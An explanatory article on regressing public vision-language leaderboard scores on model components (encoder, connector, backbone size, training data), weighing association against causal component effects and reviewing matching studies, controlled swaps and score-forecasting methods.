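# Estimating the effects of vision-language model components by regression on public leaderboard scores

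## What a leaderboard entry records and what a regression on it estimates

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by joining an existing image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination on images paired with text. Public leaderboards list benchmark scores for hundreds of these models, many of which share parts, so the same image network appears with several different language models. An analyst can therefore treat a leaderboard as a dataset with one row per model and use regression to estimate how the score varies with each part. Few published studies have fitted such a regression in full, but readers often do an informal version when they see the same image network several times near the top of a ranking and conclude that it must be good.

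### The parts of a vision-language model

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a bar chart and asks which year had the highest sales. The vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers summarising its contents. A grid of 27 by 27 patches gives 729 vectors. Common encoders are CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match images to captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

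The connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. It may be a single linear map, a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a resampler that condenses them into a smaller, fixed number of vectors, or a set of cross-attention layers that feed the vectors into the language model at several depths. The language backbone, a language model that existed before vision was added, then combines the converted vectors with the words of the question and produces the answer, "2019", one word-piece at a time.

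The parts differ greatly in size. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown for five small models. The backbone holds 48% to 87% of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the encoder 11% to 39%, and the connector 0.07% to about 4%. Four of the five models use some version of SigLIP as the encoder.

Developers usually start with an encoder and a backbone that are already trained, then train the combination in stages. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, use a typical two-stage recipe. They first train only the connector, on about 5 million samples, to align its output with the vectors the backbone uses for words. Then they train the whole model on about 12 million samples. Other developers freeze the encoder throughout or add more stages, and these choices can change the score even when the parts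 are identical.

### What the OpenVLM Leaderboard records

OpenCompass's *OpenVLM Leaderboard* suits this kind of analysis because its entries name some of a model's parts as well as its scores. OpenCompass develops evaluation tools and leaderboards for language and multimodal models. The leaderboard's six descriptive columns give the model's name, its size in billions of parameters, its language model, its vision model, whether it is open source, and a "Verified" flag. By contrast, *FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) publishes results from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's leaderboard that include names, ranks and scores, but not the models' parts.

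The scores on the OpenVLM board come from one open-source toolkit, VLMEvalKit, rather than from developers' own reports. To list a model, a developer submits code that lets the toolkit run it, and the OpenCompass team then helps with the evaluation and updates the board. Only open-source models and publicly available commercial ones qualify.

Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, describe the eight benchmarks behind the board's average:

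- MMBench v1.1, a test of all-round ability
- MMStar, 1,500 questions that people selected because a model needs the image to answer them
- MMMU, questions in the style of examinations
- MathVista, mathematics with figures
- HallusionBench, hallucination and visual illusion
- AI2D, diagrams
- OCRBench, reading text in images
- MMVet, free-form answers that GPT-4 Turbo marks

The average is the plain mean of eight benchmark scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100. SenseNova-V6-5-Pro, which led the September 2025 ranking, scored 87.3 on MMBench and 66.7 on HallusionBench, and averaged 82.2 across all eight. If any score is missing, the board leaves the average blank, so a regression on the average excludes that entry.

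Oh (2026), in *Position*, counts over 200 models on the board, with data up to 31 December 2025. It is uncertain whether the board still takes new entries in late 2026. OpenCompass had it online in June 2026, and its *VLMEvalKit* documentation, which links to a file of all the detailed results, announced a new benchmark in April 2026. But the eight-benchmark ranking in Duan and colleagues' paper stops at 17 September 2025, although they have revised the paper since. Their newer table, which runs to February 2026, uses a separate set of closed-source benchmarks. The board's header shows when it was last updated, and an analyst should record that date when downloading the file.

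A regression on components needs four facts about each model, and the board supplies them unevenly.

| Fact needed | On the board | Left for the analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder type | Name of the vision model | Grouping the names into types |
| Connector type | Nothing | All of it, from papers, model cards or code |
| Backbone parameters | Name of the language model; a size for the entry | The backbone's own parameter count |
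| Training examples | Nothing | All of it, where developers disclose it |

The size column appears to count the parameters of the whole model, not just the backbone. Duan and colleagues, for example, list Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 73.4 billion parameters in their table of video results. The difference hardly matters for large models, but it does for LLaVA-OV-0.5B, which has about twice as many parameters as its backbone (1.03 billion versus 494 million, as counted by Shin and colleagues). *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), a study of 26 models from the QwenVL and InternVL families, avoids this problem by counting only the backbone.

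Some facts about models are hard to find even by hand. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025) combines the leaderboard's average with a table of each model's encoder and language model, and the table lists Llama 3.2 Vision's encoder as "unclear". Seven of the leaderboard's top ten entries in September 2025 had no parameter count.

### The regression

Once the analyst has filled in the missing columns, the regression is:

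score = b0 + b1 (encoder type) + b2 (connector type) + b3 log(backbone parameters) + b4 log(training examples) + error

The score can be the board's average or a single benchmark. The error is the difference between the score and the sum of the other terms. Least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the values of b0 to b4 that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Encoder type is a category, so the analyst represents it with indicator variables, which equal 1 when an entry has a given property and 0 otherwise. If the data contain CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, two indicators are enough, one for SigLIP and one for DINOv2. An entry with 0 on both uses CLIP, so CLIP is the reference category. The symbol b1 then stands for two coefficients, each measuring a difference from CLIP. Connector type works the same way, with the MLP, say, as the reference.

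Backbone size and training examples enter the regression as logarithms because equal additions matter less as models grow. With logarithms to base 2, b3 is the number of points associated with each doubling, so going from 4 to 8 billion parameters counts the same as going from 36 to 72 billion. The analyst also has to choose a rule for counting training examples and apply it to every entry. The recipe of Li and colleagues, for example, could count as 12 million or 17 million, depending on whether the connector-only stage is included.

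Suppose the coefficient on SigLIP is 2.4, with a standard error of 1.1. Then, among entries with the same connector type, backbone size and number of training examples, those with SigLIP score on average 2.4 points higher than those with CLIP.

"Holding the others fixed" describes this comparison, but the regression does not need pairs of entries that match exactly. It is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The analyst first predicts from the other components whether an entry uses SigLIP, and subtracts that prediction from the SigLIP indicator. The analyst then measures how the score varies with the remainder. Where no close matches exist, the comparison depends on the form of the equation, which assumes that SigLIP adds the same number of points whatever the backbone or connector. If the gain differs from backbone to backbone, 2.4 is a kind of average over the entries that happen to be on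 the leaderboard.

The standard error measures how far the coefficient would typically move if the analyst could draw a fresh set of entries from the same process. Here, the range of two standard errors either side of the estimate is 0.2 to 4.6, which is compatible with either a trivial or a large difference. This range is probably too narrow if the analyst treats every entry as independent, because models from one family (a group from one developer that shares code, data and most components) tend to have similar errors. Ten models from one family therefore carry less information than ten unrelated models.

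R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that the fitted equation accounts for, from 0 to 1. It measures the fit of the whole equation, so it can be high even when the coefficients on individual components are badly wrong, as long as the errors offset each other across the listed models.

*TALENT* (2025) offers a real fit of a similar form, though not on leaderboard data. The paper studies a system in which a vision-language model and a separate language model together answer questions about tables. Its authors tried every combination of three sizes of each (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and fitted:

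accuracy ≈ 73.01 + 0.84 log(vision-language model size) + 2.66 log(language model size)

R-squared was 0.83. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the language model's size is associated with 1.8 more points of accuracy, and doubling the vision-language model's size with 0.6 more. The paper concludes that language capacity drives the improvement. That seems reasonable for this system, but the regression uses only nine combinations, and the smaller coefficient does not isolate the effect of vision because a vision-language model contains its own language backbone.

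### Association and component effect

A coefficient measures the association between a component and the score, which is how scores differ between listed models that have one component and listed models that have another. Someone building a model wants to know the component effect, which is how much the score would change if they replaced one component and kept everything else the same. If they replaced the encoder, for example, they would have to keep factors such as the backbone, the data and the training schedule the same.

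The two can differ by a lot. Suppose that replacing CLIP with SigLIP really adds 1.0 point. Suppose also that a certain carefully cleaned dataset adds 4 points, and that 60% of the SigLIP models used it but only 25% of otherwise comparable CLIP models did. If the regression has no term for data cleaning, then:

coefficient = component effect + (effect of cleaning × difference in its use) = 1.0 + (4 × 0.35) = 2.4

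A builder who swapped the encoder and expected 2.4 points would get 1.0. The regression output would not reveal this error, because the standard error measures only chance variation around 2.4. More entries of the same kind would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

Comparing pairs of models by eye has the same problem. *VLM@school* (2025), which tests models on German middle-school material, suggests that comparing models with the same language backbone but different fine-tuning data, such as Ovis2 16B and InternVL3 14B, can show the impact of individual parts. But these two models come from different developers, and their connectors, image resolution or training schedules may also differ.

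If the equation has the right form, a coefficient equals the component effect, apart from chance error, under four conditions:

- The regression has no omitted variable, meaning a cause of the score that is absent from the equation and correlated with a component in it. Backbone quality is an obvious candidate. Li and colleagues point out that two language models with identical parameter counts can differ greatly in the text they learned from, and that most providers do not disclose how much text that was. When they replaced parameter count with a capability score from text benchmarks, the average error of their fit to training loss across two model families fell from 0.0383 to 0.0087. Parameter count evidently misses something about backbones. If the better backbones also tend to come with SigLIP, the SigLIP coefficient absorbs part of the difference.
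- The components vary independently enough. *TALENT* secured this by running every combination of sizes. Public models offer no such guarantee, and where parts come bundled together (collinearity), the regression cannot estimate their coefficients separately with any precision. *ColorBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models perceive and reason about colour, correlated scores with encoder size across public models and found the range of encoders too narrow to support a conclusion.
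- The score did not decide which entries are on the board. If developers submit their successes and keep their failures to themselves (selective reporting), the listed models are not a fair sample of what a given part does.
- The score measures the same thing for every model. Benchmark questions in a model's training data (contamination) are one way for this to fail, but ordinary scoring rules can also do it. On MMMU, the OpenCompass board counts 42 of 1,050 questions as wrong for any model whose code cannot handle several images at once. On MMStar it counts a commercial model's refusal as a wrong answer. The toolkit changes too: OpenCompass reports that an update of August 2025 to the way it extracts answers slightly raised scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. A model that the team evaluated before the update and one that it evaluated afterwards did not sit quite the same test.

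These conditions can hold to varying degrees. A small violation may shift a coefficient by a negligible tenth of a point, while a large one may reverse its sign. An analyst cannot determine which has happened from the regression output alone, so checking requires other evidence.

The natural check is a controlled swap, which trains models under one recipe and varies only one component. Li and colleagues did this for the backbone, training models on 34 language backbones from seven families with the same SigLIP encoder, two-layer MLP connector, data and training stages. Because the researchers chose which backbone went with which encoder and data, developers' habits cannot explain the differences in score. But a new backbone changes size, training text and vocabulary together, so the swap measures their combined effect, and the result may not hold for another recipe. The method is also expensive,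 since it required training over 150 models, whereas a leaderboard file is free to download.

Views differ on how far to trust regression on leaderboard scores. The most favourable view is that public entries are numerous and varied enough for the coefficients to show, at least roughly, which components matter. A more cautious view is that the regression can predict a model's score from its description, but its coefficients should not be read as causal effects. The strictest view is that only controlled swaps can show that a component caused a difference in score.

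## The case that public entries reveal which components matter

The case for reading regression coefficients as rough component effects is that public entries cover more combinations of components than any laboratory could afford to train, show how developers actually use those components, and cost almost nothing to analyse. No single paper makes the whole case, but several have relied on part of it by comparing public models to draw conclusions about encoders, connectors, backbones or training data.

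### Coverage, realism and cost

The three encoders and four connectors named earlier make twelve combinations. Li and colleagues used 25,000 GPU-days (days of work by one processor) to train models with just one of them. Repeating their experiment for all twelve would take about 300,000 GPU-days, and every model would still have learned from the same data. The OpenVLM board lists over 200 models that developers have already trained.

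Having many entries also reduces the effect of noise. Suppose that, after accounting for the other components, scores still vary with a standard deviation of 10 points because of quirks in each developer's recipe. With 100 independent entries using CLIP and 100 using SigLIP, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a real gap of 4 points. The quirks average out only if they are unrelated to the choice of encoder, which is the same omitted-variable condition as before. But they can be large, and the analyst doesn't have to know what they are.

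Public entries may be more realistic evidence than controlled swaps, whose results may not hold for other recipes. If SigLIP entries do better than CLIP entries across dozens of developers, each with their own data and training schedule, the advantage probably doesn't depend on any one recipe. Developers also adjust the rest of the recipe to suit the components they have chosen, whereas a swap under a fixed recipe may put the new component at a disadvantage. The combined gain from a component and these adjustments is not strictly the component effect, but it may be what a builder wants to know.

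### Correlating scores with the amount of training data

The simplest analysis correlates one property of each model with its score. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) did this with training data. The result is mainly of historical interest because the models are of an older kind, which rate how well a caption matches an image instead of writing answers. But it shows how much a correlation can depend on a few entries.

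The test has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order ("the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree"). A model earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for both images, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. People scored 89.5%, and the best of 19 configurations of 12 models scored 38%.

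Thrush and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the number of images in a model's multimodal training data and its text score. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.77 when they counted captions instead of images or used either of the paper's two other scores. They call these correlations highly significant and suggest compiling more training data as one direction for the field. They do not estimate how many points a given amount of data would add.

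These figures exclude CLIP and two versions of FLAVA as outliers. Those three had by far the most data, with 400 million images for CLIP and 70 million for FLAVA, against at most 4.2 million for the other 16 configurations. Yet CLIP scored 30.75% on text, below the 38% scored by the large version of UNITER, which had about a hundredth as many images. Putting the three back, using the numbers in the paper's tables, cuts the correlation between the number of images and text score from 0.84 to about 0.19. Using the logarithm of the number of images, as in the regression described earlier, gives a correlation of about 0.65 over all 19 configurations.

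So the association survives but is weaker, and its size depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Comparing configurations trained on little data with those trained on much more also partly compares older designs with newer ones. Six of the 16 remaining configurations are recurrent networks, an older type of model, and none of the six had more than 110,000 training images.

### Grouping models by component

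*ReForm-Eval* (2023) addresses components more directly because it records each model's encoder, connector, backbone and training data. It tested 16 public models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from 61 existing datasets, then averaged the scores of models that shared a component. The evaluation ran on eight GPUs and used a 10% sample of the questions, which suggests that this kind of study takes little compute compared with training.

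The paper uses two scoring methods. Under generation scoring, the model writes an answer and the evaluators check it. Under likelihood scoring, the evaluators treat the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model does not lose points for formatting a correct answer badly.

Models with the large ViT-G encoder generally did better than those with CLIP's smaller ViT-L, which did better than those with ImageBind, an encoder also designed for other kinds of input. Among language backbones, Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned for conversation, did better than plain LLaMA, and FlanT5 seemed the best. The best connector depended on the encoder. With ViT-L, a linear map was consistently best, averaging 34.9 on perception under generation scoring, compared with 32.7 for the Perceiver, a resampler. With ViT-G, the Perceiver and another resampler, the Q-Former, both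 did well.

The paper also reports an interaction between the language model and the vision encoder: LLaMA2 seemed to do better with the smaller ViT-L, and Vicuna with the larger ViT-G. If that is right, the regression needs an extra term for each pairing. Public entries include many pairings, so in principle they are a good place to look for such patterns. But only two models in this dataset, LLaVA and Cheetor, use LLaMA2, one with each encoder. They also have different connectors and training data, so the LLaMA2 result compares two whole models and doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

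Other groups are similarly thin:

- Both FlanT5 models also use ViT-G and a Q-Former. *ReForm-Eval* itself links FlanT5's lead to the fact that the two models are BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the strongest performers overall.
- None of the four LLaMA models uses ViT-G, while five of the eight Vicuna models do, so part of Vicuna's lead may belong to the encoder.
- The three ViT-L models with a linear connector have Vicuna or LLaMA2 as their backbone. The three with other connectors all have plain LLaMA, so the linear map's advantage could equally be an advantage of the backbone.

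The paper's conclusions about training data are also based on small groups of models. To assess COCO, a set of images with human-written captions, it compared three models that had COCO in their pre-training data with two that did not. The COCO group had the better average rank on nine of the 12 tasks, including several with no COCO images. The paper concludes that such high-quality data is crucial. But the groups also differed in the quantity of their data. One of the three COCO models, BLIP-2, had 129 million pre-training examples, while the two models without COCO had about 0.6 million and 5 million.

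In *ReForm-Eval*, the three models that passed very few vectors from the encoder to the language model did badly. Two of them used ImageBind and passed only a single vector. The paper says it is uncertain whether the encoder or the small number of vectors caused the poor results. The same caution would apply to most of its other groupings, yet the paper advises builders to choose ViT-G.

### Matching models that differ in one respect

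Matching deals with this problem by discarding most of the entries. The analyst looks for two models that share every recorded part except one and subtracts one score from the other. In terms of the regression, if two models have the same encoder, connector and backbone size, those terms cancel:

difference in score = b4 × (difference in log training examples) + difference in errors

If both models come from the same developer, much of the unrecorded recipe also cancels out of the comparison. Matching also avoids assuming that a component adds the same number of points to every model, since each pair gives its own estimate. It is probably the best method for someone who has only public entries.

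*ReForm-Eval*'s data contain one well-matched pair of models, the FlanT5 and Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP, which share an encoder, a type of connector and a training procedure. Under generation scoring, the FlanT5 version scored higher on all eight groups of skills, with 73.9 to 63.0 on visual reasoning, for example. Under likelihood scoring, the Vicuna version scored higher on four of the six groups tested. Even a well-matched pair therefore can't show which backbone is better overall, because the result depends on how evaluators score the answers.

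Hua, Tang and colleagues (2024) matched models more systematically in *MMComposition*. They tested 54 models on 4,342 questions about how objects, attributes and relations combine in an image. Random guessing scores 30.15 on this benchmark, the best model scored 67.95, and the best human expert scored 90.31. They then compared models that, by their account, differed only in image resolution or only in the amount of training data.

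| Models compared | What changed | Scores | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvLLaVA-7B | Resolution, 768 to 1024 pixels | 42.40 to 47.32 | +4.92 |
| ConvLLaVA-7B | Resolution, 768 to 1536 | 42.40 to 45.52 | +3.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-HR-13B | Resolution, 336 to 1024 | 36.07 to 46.02 | +9.95 |
| DeepStack-L-7B | Resolution, 672 to 1344 | 39.75 to 40.26 | +0.51 |
| Mini-Gemini-13B | Resolution, 768 to 1536 | 43.74 to 41.99 | −1.75 |
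| Mini-Gemini-34B | Resolution, 768 to 1536 | 53.06 to 51.48 | −1.58 |
| INF-LLaVA | Training data, 1.25 to 2.56 million | 43.04 to 43.32 | +0.28 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2 and V1.2-Plus | Training data, 1.2 to 12 million | 59.61 to 64.94 | +5.33 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that higher resolution improves performance, and they describe the Mini-Gemini results as unexpected. The six comparisons show an average gain of about 2.5 points, but individual results range from a loss of nearly 2 points to a gain of nearly 10. The largest gain comes from the only pair of models from different research teams, so differences in recipe may account for some of it. Models from the same team can also differ in more than resolution. For example, the ConvLLaVA models pass 144, 256 and 576 vectors to the backbone as resolution rises. I read these results as evidence that resolution can matter a good deal in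 some designs, not as an estimate of its general effect.

The data comparisons give direct estimates of the regression's b4, the number of points gained per doubling of training examples. INF-LLaVA gained about 0.3 points from one doubling. InternVL-Chat gained 5.33 points from a tenfold increase, or about 1.6 per doubling. Both estimates have the expected sign, but they differ fivefold, so they do not determine b4 precisely. A third pair, InternVL-Chat-V1.5 and InternVL2-26B, shows a gain of 3.5 points, but the paper gives no dataset size for either model.

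They report that larger language backbones do better when the encoder and training data stay the same. The wider ranking mostly follows this pattern. InternVL2's score rises from 42.06 at 1 billion parameters to 58.47 at 8 billion and 67.95 at 40 billion, then slips to 67.28 at 76 billion. In the SliME family, however, the 13-billion model scored 42.63 and the 7-billion model 43.45. Even within a family, the encoder and training data may differ between model sizes.

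They also claim that the encoder matters more once the backbone reaches roughly 34 to 70 billion parameters. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, scored only 59.71, below several open models. They attribute this partly to how it shrinks large images. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-4o with a model matched on its components.

Matching also leaves few models to compare. The comparisons of resolution and data together use only 17 of the 54 models. Hua and colleagues trained five models of their own to find out whether combining several encoders helps.

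### Fitting a line to leaderboard entries

The closest thing to the regression itself is a small analysis in an appendix by Li and colleagues. They took 17 vision-language models from OpenCompass's leaderboard, along with the language model behind each. For every language model they averaged eight text-only benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. For every vision-language model they averaged the eight image benchmarks that make up the OpenVLM board's own average. The fitted line was:

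multimodal score = 0.23 × text score + 59.20

The slope means that a model is expected to score 2.3 points higher on images if its backbone scores 10 points higher on text. The line predicts a multimodal score of 68.4 for a backbone that scores 40 on text and 77.6 for one that scores 80, so doubling the text score goes with a gain of about 9 points. The intercept, 59.20, is the line's value at a text score of zero and shouldn't be read as what a model could achieve without a working backbone.

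The two scores rank the models in a similar order. Spearman's correlation, which compares the two orders and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.791. If the scores were unrelated, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance would be below 0.001. With 17 models the exact value is still uncertain, and a rough 95% range is 0.45 to 0.93 if the models count as independent. The appendix gives no standard error for the slope, but if the ordinary correlation is about as high as Spearman's, the standard error would be close to 0.05, which puts the slope somewhere between 0.14 and 0.32.

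Across the 17 models, better language models go with better vision-language models on this leaderboard, and the association is unlikely to be a fluke. But the regression can't establish that the backbone causes the whole 2.3 points, because text score is the only predictor, and encoder, connector and training data are all omitted variables. A developer with a strong language model probably also has good image data and skilled engineers, in which case the slope overstates what the backbone contributes by itself. The researchers also chose the 17 models as representative rather than sampling them at random.

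The same 17 models could not support the full regression either. It has eight coefficients to estimate: two for the three encoder types, three for the four connector types, and one each for backbone size, training examples and the constant. That leaves nine degrees of freedom for estimating the error, and some combinations of encoder and connector would appear once or not at all.

Li and colleagues say only that the correlation suggests a stronger textual foundation generally leads to better multimodal performance. They use it as a reason to run controlled experiments, not as a substitute for them.

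A larger study could also test whether a component matters for some tasks and not others. *HEMM* (2024), a framework for evaluating multimodal models, sorts its datasets by the skills they require, by how information flows between text and image, and by real-world use. An analyst could fit a separate regression for each category, so that if an encoder improved text reading, for example, the gain would not be hidden in an overall average. According to the paper, *HEMM*'s tests cover only a subset of possible skills and uses.

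No published study appears to have included encoder, connector, backbone and training data in one regression on public scores. The argument from coverage is strongest for such a regression, because separating the effects of four kinds of component at once requires many varied entries. The existing studies use between 16 and 54 models and examine one component at a time. They give reasonable support to the claim that the backbone matters, since the matched comparisons and the line fitted to 17 models agree on it. For encoders and connectors, public comparisons have so far produced hypotheses worth testing but few numbers that a builder could rely on.

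## The case for using public entries to forecast scores, not to assign causes

Someone choosing between existing models may want to know how one of them would score on a test that nobody has run on it yet. A forecast is enough for this. Knowing that a model uses SigLIP helps to predict its score, whether SigLIP raises scores or merely tends to appear in models that are good for other reasons. The middle view is therefore that regression on public entries can be used for forecasting, but that its coefficients shouldn't be treated as estimates of component effects.

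### How two sets of coefficients can give the same forecasts

On a hypothetical leaderboard, every SigLIP model has an MLP connector and every CLIP model has a resampler. Two proposed sets of coefficients start from 40 points for a CLIP model with a resampler and a backbone of 1 billion parameters, and add 3 points for each doubling of the backbone. Set A adds 6 points for SigLIP and none for the MLP, while Set B subtracts 2 points for SigLIP and adds 8 for the MLP.

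| Model | On the board? | Forecast, Set A | Forecast, Set B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, resampler, 8 billion | Yes | 49 | 49 |
| SigLIP, MLP, 8 billion | Yes | 55 | 55 |
| SigLIP, MLP, 32 billion | Yes | 61 | 61 |
| SigLIP, resampler, 8 billion | No | 55 | 47 |

The two sets give the same forecast for every listed model, so they have the same errors and the same R-squared. Any other pair of coefficients that adds up to 6 would fit equally well. Their forecasts differ only for combinations that nobody has built, such as the one in the last row. A builder who replaced CLIP with SigLIP and kept the resampler would get that combination, and the score would rise by 6 points under Set A but fall by 2 under Set B.

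Real components rarely coincide this perfectly, but a few exceptions make little difference to forecasting accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 200 entries break the pattern, that Set A is correct, and that scores scatter around its forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The sets differ by 8 points on those 10 entries. The root mean squared error (RMSE), a common measure of accuracy, would be 10.0 for Set A and about 10.2 for Set B. An analyst comparing forecasts would hardly notice the difference, even though Set B has the wrong sign for the encoder.

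The same substitution makes forecasts robust to missing information. If the leaderboard doesn't record connectors, the SigLIP coefficient becomes 6, but the forecasts for listed models stay the same. Omitting a variable can therefore bias a coefficient without changing the forecasts, as long as new models keep the same combinations of parts.

### Forecasting missing scores for vision-language models

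Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, treat forecasting as filling gaps in a table of scores. The table has 108 models as rows and 176 datasets as columns. They made the datasets by splitting 36 benchmarks into separate tasks. They ran the models themselves, using code from VLMEvalKit and similar toolkits, then hid some of the scores and tried to recover them. They aim to save computing time. They estimate that testing a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 benchmarks takes about 20 hours on one A100 processor.

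The basic method, probabilistic matrix factorization, is also common in recommender systems, which predict how users will rate items. It has four steps:

1. Give each model a vector, U, and each dataset a vector of the same length, V. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. About 10 numbers per vector were enough.
2. Assume that each score is the product of the two vectors plus random error. The product here is the dot product: multiply the first number in U by the first in V, the second by the second, and so on, then add the results.
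3. Look for vectors that reproduce the known scores, with a prior assumption that pulls every number towards zero. Zhao and colleagues draw 100 plausible sets of vectors using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method.
4. For each missing score, average the 100 products to get the forecast. Their spread measures how uncertain the forecast is.

If each vector had only two numbers, a model at (1.0, −0.5) and a dataset at (0.6, 0.4) would give a forecast of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on the method's normalised score scale.

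This basic version forecasts well even without information about components. When Zhao and colleagues hid 20% of the scores, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 5.1 percentage points on average. A simple alternative, which averages the model's mean score, the dataset's mean score and the overall mean, was off by 12.5. With 80% hidden, the errors were 8.1 and 12.8 points, but with 95% hidden, the simple average did better.

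Most of the forecasting power evidently comes from scores on other datasets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to benchmarks that may test the same skill and partly to similarities in how developers build and train models. They also found that different datasets rank the models fairly consistently. Accurate forecasts based on these scores are therefore not evidence that the analyst understands what the components do.

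### Adding backbone size, encoder and family

Zhao and colleagues then add a term for each model's recorded features:

model vector = U + (size vector × backbone size) + encoder vector + family vector

Models with the same encoder type share one encoder vector, and models in the same family share one family vector. Suppose CLIP's vector is (0.1, 0.2). For the dataset with vector (0.6, 0.4), using CLIP adds 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 to the forecast. The paper's model features don't include connector type or training data, although the family vector may capture some of the effect of both.

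The features should be most useful for new models, which have few scores of their own. To test this, the researchers added seven models: two from Qwen2-VL, three from Qwen2.5-VL and two from DeepSeek-VL. They supplied all the old models' scores and either 20% or 50% of the new models' scores. These are the RMSEs for the new models on the original datasets:

| Forecasting method | 20% of scores known | 50% of scores known |
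| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mean | 0.390 | 0.389 |
| Average of model, dataset and overall means | 0.303 | 0.311 |
| Matrix factorization without features | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| Matrix factorization with features and flexible priors | 0.297 | 0.228 |

The error figures appear to combine accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, with BARTScore, a measure of written answers that uses a different scale and has much larger errors. An error of 0.297 therefore doesn't mean 30 percentage points.

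With half the scores known, the full method's error was 14% lower than the error of the version without features. With a fifth known, it was only 2% lower than the error from averaging means, a small advantage for a test on only seven models. The paper also assigns all seven to a "Qwen" family that had just one earlier member, Qwen-VL-Chat, so the old data could provide little information about their family vector.

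The features also don't account for all of the improvement. The full method has flexible priors too, which let the data determine the centre and spread of the vectors instead of fixing them in advance. The researchers tested the two changes separately on the original 108 models, using a version of the method that handles several scoring measures at once. With 90% of scores hidden, the RMSE was 0.294 with neither change, 0.274 with features alone, 0.267 with flexible priors alone and 0.268 with both. Once the priors were flexible, adding features didn't improve the overall result, though it slightly reduced the error on the accuracy measure, from 0.142 to 0.138.

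For comparison, the researchers replaced the features with clusters of models that had similar scores. A real forecaster couldn't do this, because finding the clusters requires the complete table. The clusters gave better forecasts than the features when scores were scarce, which suggests that backbone size, encoder and family miss much of what makes models similar.

The hardest test supplied no scores for the new entries. Features improved the forecasts slightly when only the model or only the dataset was new, but when both were new, the forecasts were less accurate than the overall mean. Zhao and colleagues reply that this situation is rare, because developers usually publish some scores with a new model. That is a fair defence of using the method for forecasting. But a new model with no scores is also the case most like the component regression, because the forecast has to come from the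 model's description, and in this test the description helped little without scores.

### What the encoder terms measure

Zhao and colleagues also use the fitted vectors to compare encoders, in what they call a showcase analysis. For each pairing of encoder type and dataset, they take the dot product of the two vectors, as in the 0.14 calculated above for CLIP. CLIP and DINO showed improvements on a few datasets, while SigLIP and the other types seemed less effective. This result conflicts with controlled encoder comparisons.

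Each of these numbers is a kind of regression coefficient that measures how much the encoder label changes the forecast, given the model's family, backbone size and individual vector. Different terms can account for the same score differences, as the encoder and connector did in Sets A and B. Suppose all the models in one family use the same encoder, no other model uses it, and the family scores 6 points higher than its other features predict. The encoder, the family or both together could account for the 6 points.

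The prior determines the split arbitrarily. It penalises the squares of the numbers, so an even split (3² + 3² = 18) has a smaller penalty than giving all 6 points to one term (6² = 36). If we ignore the models' individual vectors, the fit would assign 3 points to the encoder and 3 to the family. The forecast would still be right, but the encoder's 3 points would come from the prior, not from evidence about encoders. How much this affects the published comparison depends on which models have each encoder label.

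### Predicting language models from a few capabilities

Much of the method for forecasting from public scores comes from research on text-only language models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks along which models differ most. The first combination, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, so three numbers per model are almost enough to reconstruct all its scores. The researchers interpret the second combination as reasoning and the third as programming.

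They then link these capabilities to the computing power used in training, which they estimate as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word):

capability = family intercept + family slope × log(training compute)

Within each family, the line fits the first capability with an R-squared above 0.9. Some families get more capability from the same amount of compute, so each needs its own intercept and slope. A second equation predicts performance on a harder task from the three capabilities, using the same weights for every family. An S-shaped curve keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1.

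Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then forecast the scores of 30 larger, more powerful models. In earlier research, ability on some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, had reportedly appeared suddenly as models grew. Forecasts from capabilities were much more accurate than forecasts from training compute. The researchers published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They report that the forecasts remained accurate. This is strong evidence for forecasting, because nobody could have adjusted the equations to fit scores that didn't exist yet.

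A family's intercept and slope combine the effects of its architecture, training data and everything else its developer did. If one family's line is higher, its recipe is more efficient overall, but the equations don't show which components are responsible.

The low number of dimensions also limits the value of adding benchmarks. If eight benchmarks amount to about three independent measurements, a ninth of the same kind will be easy to forecast but will add little information about each model. Separating the effects of an encoder and a connector requires models that combine them differently, however many benchmarks are used.

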